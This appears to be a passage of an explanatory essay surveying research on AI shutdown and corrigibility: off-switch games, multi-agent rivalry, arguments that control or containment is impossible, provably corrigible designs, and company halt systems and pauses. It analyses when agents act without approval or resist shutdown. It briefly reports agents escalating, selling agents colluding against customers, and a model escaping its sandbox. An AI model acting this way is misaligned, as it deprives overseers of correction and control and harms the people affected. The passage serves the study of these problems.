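Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about when this reason leads to resistance. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A patient agent will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss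 it will accept. Negotiating agents need some of this patience, since an agent that bargains over a ten-month contract has to care about the tenth month.

The theorems hold only under certain conditions, so developers could try to train an agent that violates one of those conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition whose violation would clearly help keep an agent under control and clearly leave it useful.

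### Why an uncertain agent waits for approval

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) looked for a goal that would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot has a plan that may help or harm a person. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

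Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of costing them 20. If the person always decides correctly, its choices are worth:

- **acting immediately:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- **switching itself off:** 0
- **waiting:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6 because the person will block the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or do harm.

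Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*. At an error rate of 20% this is 4.4, and the robot still waits. Once the rate exceeds about 46%, the robot does better by acting without permission. A robot certain that the plan was good would have no reason to tolerate even rare errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

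People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the model, a person therefore approves a plan worth *u* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*/β</sup>), where *e* is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and β (beta) measures how prone the person is to error. When β is 1, the person has about a 73% chance of approving a plan worth 1 and a more than 99% chance of approving a plan worth 5. As β grows, the chance of approving any given plan approaches 50%.

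Suppose also that the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma). Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that the robot waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

When the robot's uncertainty σ and the person's error parameter β both equal 1, the robot waits if it expects the plan to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Above this range, it acts without asking, and below this range, it switches itself off. Doubling σ widens the range to ±2, while doubling β instead narrows it to ±0.25.

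The proof compares waiting with acting when μ is positive. Waiting makes a difference only if the person refuses, so its advantage is the average of −*u*/(1 + *e*<sup>*u*/β</sup>). Agrawal and colleagues rewrite this average using a bell curve centred on μ − σ²/2β and a function whose value at −*u* is the negative of its value at *u*. When the curve's centre is zero, the positive and negative values cancel out, so waiting and acting have the same average value for the robot.

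Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it as uncertain as possible would not be a good solution. They also found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They assume that the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

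Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered the bell curve and the error formula unrealistic in most cases, so they extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a robot that infers what a person wants from what they communicate in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They again found that when people are imperfect, only an uncertain robot will leave its switch alone.

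All these versions assume that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. If training has instead produced a system whose goal is to make paperclips, the person's decision contains no information about paperclips, so the system has no reason to wait for it.

### Agents that would each wait alone

An agent that waits for human approval when it is alone may act without it when it has a rival. In an early version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries' AI systems, A and B, that both detect a flaw threatening the world's undersea cables. Each system can respond immediately, wait for its government's approval or switch itself off. If both wait, the governments can coordinate, but if only one acts, it protects its own country first and delays the other's response. The table gives A's payoff first.

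| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A waits. B does the same when A is off, so each system is corrigible on its own. When both are on, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to wait, but also for both to act, because a system whose rival acts gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting.

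A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If B acts with probability *q*, A gets 3*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − *q* by acting and 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 4*q* by waiting, so acting is better when *q* is above two-thirds. If A and B each suspect strongly enough that the other will act, both can end up acting, which confirms their suspicions. Similarly, agents on Anthropic's shared server escalated after mistaking interference for deliberate obstruction.

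More rivals make this worse. Suppose A faces eleven systems instead of one, and its payoffs are the same as before but now depend on whether any of the eleven acts. If each independently has a 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 69%, which is enough to make A act too.

Letting one side move first could help. If B can see that A is waiting, B does better by waiting too, and A can foresee this. A penalty of more than 1 for acting without approval would also work, because waiting would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. But someone would need the authority to impose it on both countries' systems.

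The published version of the paper shows that rivalry is not necessary. Two agents run advertising campaigns for the same firm, under one manager who can stop either campaign. Both agents want the firm to make money, but each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each would wait for the manager if the other were off.

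If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to one and 60% to the other. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch without asking. One agent then expects to lose about 0.10 and the other to gain about 0.10, although each would expect to gain about 0.40 if both waited.

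The problem would disappear if the manager were perfectly rational and knew what the campaigns would earn. An agent that waits only gives the manager more options, and such a manager would always pick the best one for everyone, since they all share the same payoff. Waiting would therefore never be worse than acting. The two countries do not share a payoff, so better overseers alone would not keep a country that waited from falling behind.

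Agrawal and colleagues also proved that any number of agents with a common payoff keep waiting if the value of their actions together is the sum of the separate values. A small interaction between the actions is enough to break this result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 alone, and 0.15 more if a second agent also acts. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55, above the 0.5 threshold, so the first agent stops waiting. Agents that trade in one market or edit the same software affect each other's results all the time.

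These results assume that the agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. The general theory also assumes a single overseer, and Agrawal and colleagues expect several overseers with different interests to make control harder.

A group's behaviour can also be hard to predict from the quality of its oversight. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled two agents that were unsure whether their interests conflicted. In some cases, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the supervisor became less rational. A developer could not assume that a change in the supervisor's rationality would affect a pair of agents as it would a single agent.

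### Arguments that control is impossible

Some researchers doubt that people could fully control even one very advanced system. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car could obey in four ways:

- **Explicit control:** it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** it stops at the first safe place.
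- **Aligned control:** it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** it never waits for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from exercise.

Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people who keep control can give dangerous orders and people who hand it over are no longer in charge. For example, if a self-driving car takes its passenger's orders less literally, a careless order can do less harm, but the passenger also decides less.

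Bad orders are also a risk with other powerful technologies, and societies limit that risk by dividing authority, for example by requiring two people to approve a dangerous step. Yampolskiy considers partial safety insufficient when a mistake could end humanity, so his conclusion depends on a standard of complete safety. His argument is much weaker against the claim that people could keep enough control to make disaster unlikely.

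Yampolskiy analyses a single self-improving superintelligence and says that several would be harder to make safe. He also quotes a proof that nobody can control every advanced AI. Even if developers proved one system safe, somebody could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered copy, or build a different system that is unsafe. Because this problem comes from having many owners, it would remain even if each owner could control its own system perfectly.

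*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) offers a mathematical proof that containment is impossible. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will finish or run forever.

1. Suppose there is a checker that can take any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
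2. Take any calculation that is harmless in itself. Write a new program that runs the calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, does something harmful.
3. This new program harms people only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether it will.
4. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every calculation. The checker therefore cannot exist.

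The proof shows that no checker can be right about every possible program, but people can still check particular programs, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. People could run only programs they had proved harmless. This would exclude some harmless programs, but if the proofs were correct, it would also exclude every harmful one. They would need a useful system built so that they could check it.

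Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say methods for proving software correct work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. In their view, a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. It is reasonable to doubt how useful a checkable system could be, but the halting problem does not imply that every program capable of helping with an epidemic is impossible to check, and nobody has proved this.

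Existing proofs fall far short of what such a system would need. Duclaux and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to show how small programs such as FairBot would behave towards each other, but nobody can yet prove comparable facts about a large neural network acting in the open world. For the most capable models, developers rely on evidence instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before frontier training runs continue. OpenAI describes these arguments as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable.

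Developers can sometimes verify a program that limits what an agent can do, instead of verifying the agent itself. The owner of the $15,000 car could have an ordinary program reject any binding offer below $12,000. That program might be a few lines long and easy to verify, even if the agent is unpredictable. But as in the simulated towns, this works only for limits that software can recognise.

### Agents designed to accept correction

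Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes designing agents around correction from the start. Each agent has five objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are large enough that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Suppose acting without approval loses the agent 200 points on the first objective, while everything else combined can change its score by at most 140. The agent then scores at least 60 points lower by not asking, however valuable the task is.

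In the off-switch game, the robot waits because the person may know better. Nayebi's agent waits even if the person often makes mistakes, so it would wait in situations where the robot would act. That makes it easier to control but does not guarantee good results, since the person may approve a harmful plan. Nayebi proves that the design benefits people on average if the person reliably stops plans that look harmful and shutting down is safe.

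A real agent would learn these objectives imperfectly. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the chance of breaking a safety rule has an upper limit proportional to the combined error in the agent's objectives and planning. If three safety margins are each 60 points and the combined error is 1 point, the limit is 3 × 1/60, or 5%. If the error is 20 points, the limit is 100%, so the proof no longer provides any guarantee.

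The guarantee for a series of decisions has a more serious weakness. It requires every safety margin to be larger than a term for what is at stake in later steps. Let γ (gamma) be how much the agent values the next step compared with the present one, and let *w* be the weight of the fourth objective. The smallest margin is less than *w*, while the term for later steps is greater than 8*w*γ/(1 − γ), so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9. The proof therefore covers only extremely impatient agents, which would make poor negotiators. Thornley's third theorem also suggests this conflict between patience and control.

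Even for such an agent, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If γ is 1/10, the upper limit on the chance of failure is about 11,000 times as high for five steps as for one. An agent this impatient loses almost nothing by its own measure if it breaks a rule later, so even a small planning error can allow late violations.

Nayebi also uses the halting problem to prove that no procedure can always determine whether an agent that an attacker might have altered will ever resist correction. But Nayebi shows that a check over a limited number of steps can be fast, and that a developer could prove the result to an outsider without revealing the model. In practice, the tests for honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, and Nayebi says that agents using tools for hours will need richer data. Sampling can also miss rare failures, since an agent that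 fails once in 300 runs has about a 4% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row.

Any agent that Nayebi's agent creates has to inherit the five objectives, but a rival's agents do not. In the cable dispute, two agents with this design would both wait and get 6 each. If only A had this design and B acted, A would wait and get 2, although acting too would have given it 3, so A's owner might prefer an agent that was harder to control.

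### When overseers cannot judge a plan

Even if an agent always waits for approval, somebody must be able to judge its plan. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that familiar forms of oversight assume that overseers and those they oversee have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can supervise an independent central bank because it can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

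People's methods of controlling an AI system could all fail together if the system were far more intelligent than any person. Overseers might be unable to follow its explanations, tell which results it had caused, or be sure that a penalty would work. Better tools could reveal reasoning that is currently hidden inside an AI system, but they would not help if people still could not understand that reasoning.

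Rost tests this argument on an imagined superintelligence with a narrow legal role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. The system fails four of six requirements for good governance simply because it is so much more capable than humans. For example, a system that outperforms every human institution is likely to gain more and more responsibilities, even if each transfer is lawful.

Rost leaves open whether people could correct or shut down such a system. A design might make the system unable to resist, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system this capable. The system might also accept correction because it shared people's goals, or because it concluded that keeping their trust was worthwhile.

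One objection is that the result is circular, because the requirements come from democratic theory and the imagined system is, by definition, beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the accountability requirement, while a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing partly fails the legitimacy requirement. This shows that the test does not reject everything. However, people can sometimes judge a result without understanding how it was achieved, as when patients can tell that a fever has gone without knowing how the drug works. Rost partly accepts this, and suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

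The off-switch game is a rough guide to other settings. Overseers who cannot judge a plan have a high β. If β rises from 1 to 5 and the agent's uncertainty stays at 1, the range in which it waits shrinks from ±0.5 to ±0.1. A system may therefore be less likely to ask overseers who struggle to evaluate its plans.

Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals could keep one another in check, so that people would not depend on a single one. This would fail if the systems colluded, as Anthropic's selling agents did against their customers.

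### One owner or several

The owner of an AI system can also stop it without its consent by cutting off its access to the computers it runs on. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for doing this across the company's research computers. The system connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop all model output if the system itself goes down.

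Thirty-five seconds is short for a training run but long for agents that are already dealing with others. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents set up programs that sent 30 requests a second, so such a program could send about 1,050 more requests before it stopped. On the MIT students' food-trading platform, buyers and sellers could reach a deal in 22 seconds. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes somebody to decide to intervene.

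A halt system avoids the two countries' problem when all the agents belong to one company. If two agents are about to act because each expects the other to, a single order can stop both, so neither gains at the other's expense. But OpenAI's system covers only its own research computers, so it cannot stop agents running on a competitor's.

A company can also pause development of its systems on its own. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A joint pause is harder to arrange. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but the companies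 might struggle to agree.

A joint stop is harder to achieve when each owner could gain more by continuing alone. Suppose two companies face the payoffs from the cable dispute, with "wait" meaning that a company halts its systems. Each does at least as well on average by halting if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to halt too, so good evidence about the rival's intentions could be enough to persuade it to halt. But if a company that continued alone got 7 instead of 4, it would do better to continue whatever its rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need a penalty or another binding commitment as well as trust.

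Halt systems like OpenAI's could help rival companies stop together once they had agreed to. Each company would still need evidence that the other had connected all its machines to the system and would not restart them early. A company with a secret cluster could show its competitor that its other machines had really halted while the secret cluster kept running.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, OpenAI wants developers to accept shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie or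 what a developer would have to do to pass it.
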